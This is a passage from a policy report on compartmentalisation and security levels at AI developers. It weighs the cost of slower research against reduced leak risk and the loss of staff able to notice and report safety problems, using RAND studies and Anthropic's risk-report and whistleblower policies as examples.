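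This evidence makes it plausible that the limits work when people follow them, but it can't show how much they would reduce theft at an AI developer. A company could test its approval process by having trusted employees submit improper requests and counting how many are approved.

### What the limits cost

Dr Chen can ask her question in one message at a company without compartments, but at level 5 it has to pass through several people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas, which compartments make difficult. Nobody has measured how much compartments would slow research.

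Suppose the rules slow a company's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and a leak of all its methods would erase a 12-month lead over its rivals. The rules are then worthwhile only if they lower the yearly chance of such a leak by more than 10 percentage points. Dividing 300 researchers into ten groups would do so if each researcher had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. If that chance were 0.01 per cent, the original risk would be only 3 per cent, and the rules would lose the company more time than they saved.

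The experts in RAND's 2026 study disagreed about this trade-off. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was expensive and that the threat required it, but they differed on whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company. They disagreed more fundamentally about physical protections such as soundproofed rooms, which some doubted companies needed at all.

Experts in the 2024 study disagreed more. Some thought level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, much of the expense of level 5 is wasted. Companies can't wait for the answer, because secure buildings and clearances can take years to arrange.

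Compartmentalisation makes leaks less likely by limiting how many people have access, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice safety problems. If each of 300 employees has a 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a serious flaw in a safety test, the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. If only 20 people can see the test, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

Anthropic has already made a small tradeoff of this kind. It publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with sensitive details removed, and used to promise the full version to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the full version to at least 200 employees, while the others get one with minimal redactions. It explained that some information matters for assessing risk but is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Yet its policy also relies on employees who have the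 full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

The same controls can expose legitimate whistleblowers. A hidden marker that identifies an engineer who sold a training recipe would also identify one who gave a regulator evidence of a suppressed safety test. Monitoring and publication reviews could discourage the second engineer from speaking at all. Even an anonymous report offers little protection if only six people have seen the document it describes.

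Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this by including whistleblower protection, starting at level 2. Staff should be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. But the wording covers only security concerns, so it leaves out a researcher who thinks that a model is dangerous or that managers have misled the public about it.

Anthropic's policy goes further in this respect. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says agreements not to criticise the company will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These promises help only employees who have seen enough to recognise a problem.

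A company could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment, but each of them would be an unusually valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's policy allows it to split the complete risk report among several outside reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. That limits what any one reviewer could leak, but they might all miss a problem that shows up only when someone compares two parts.
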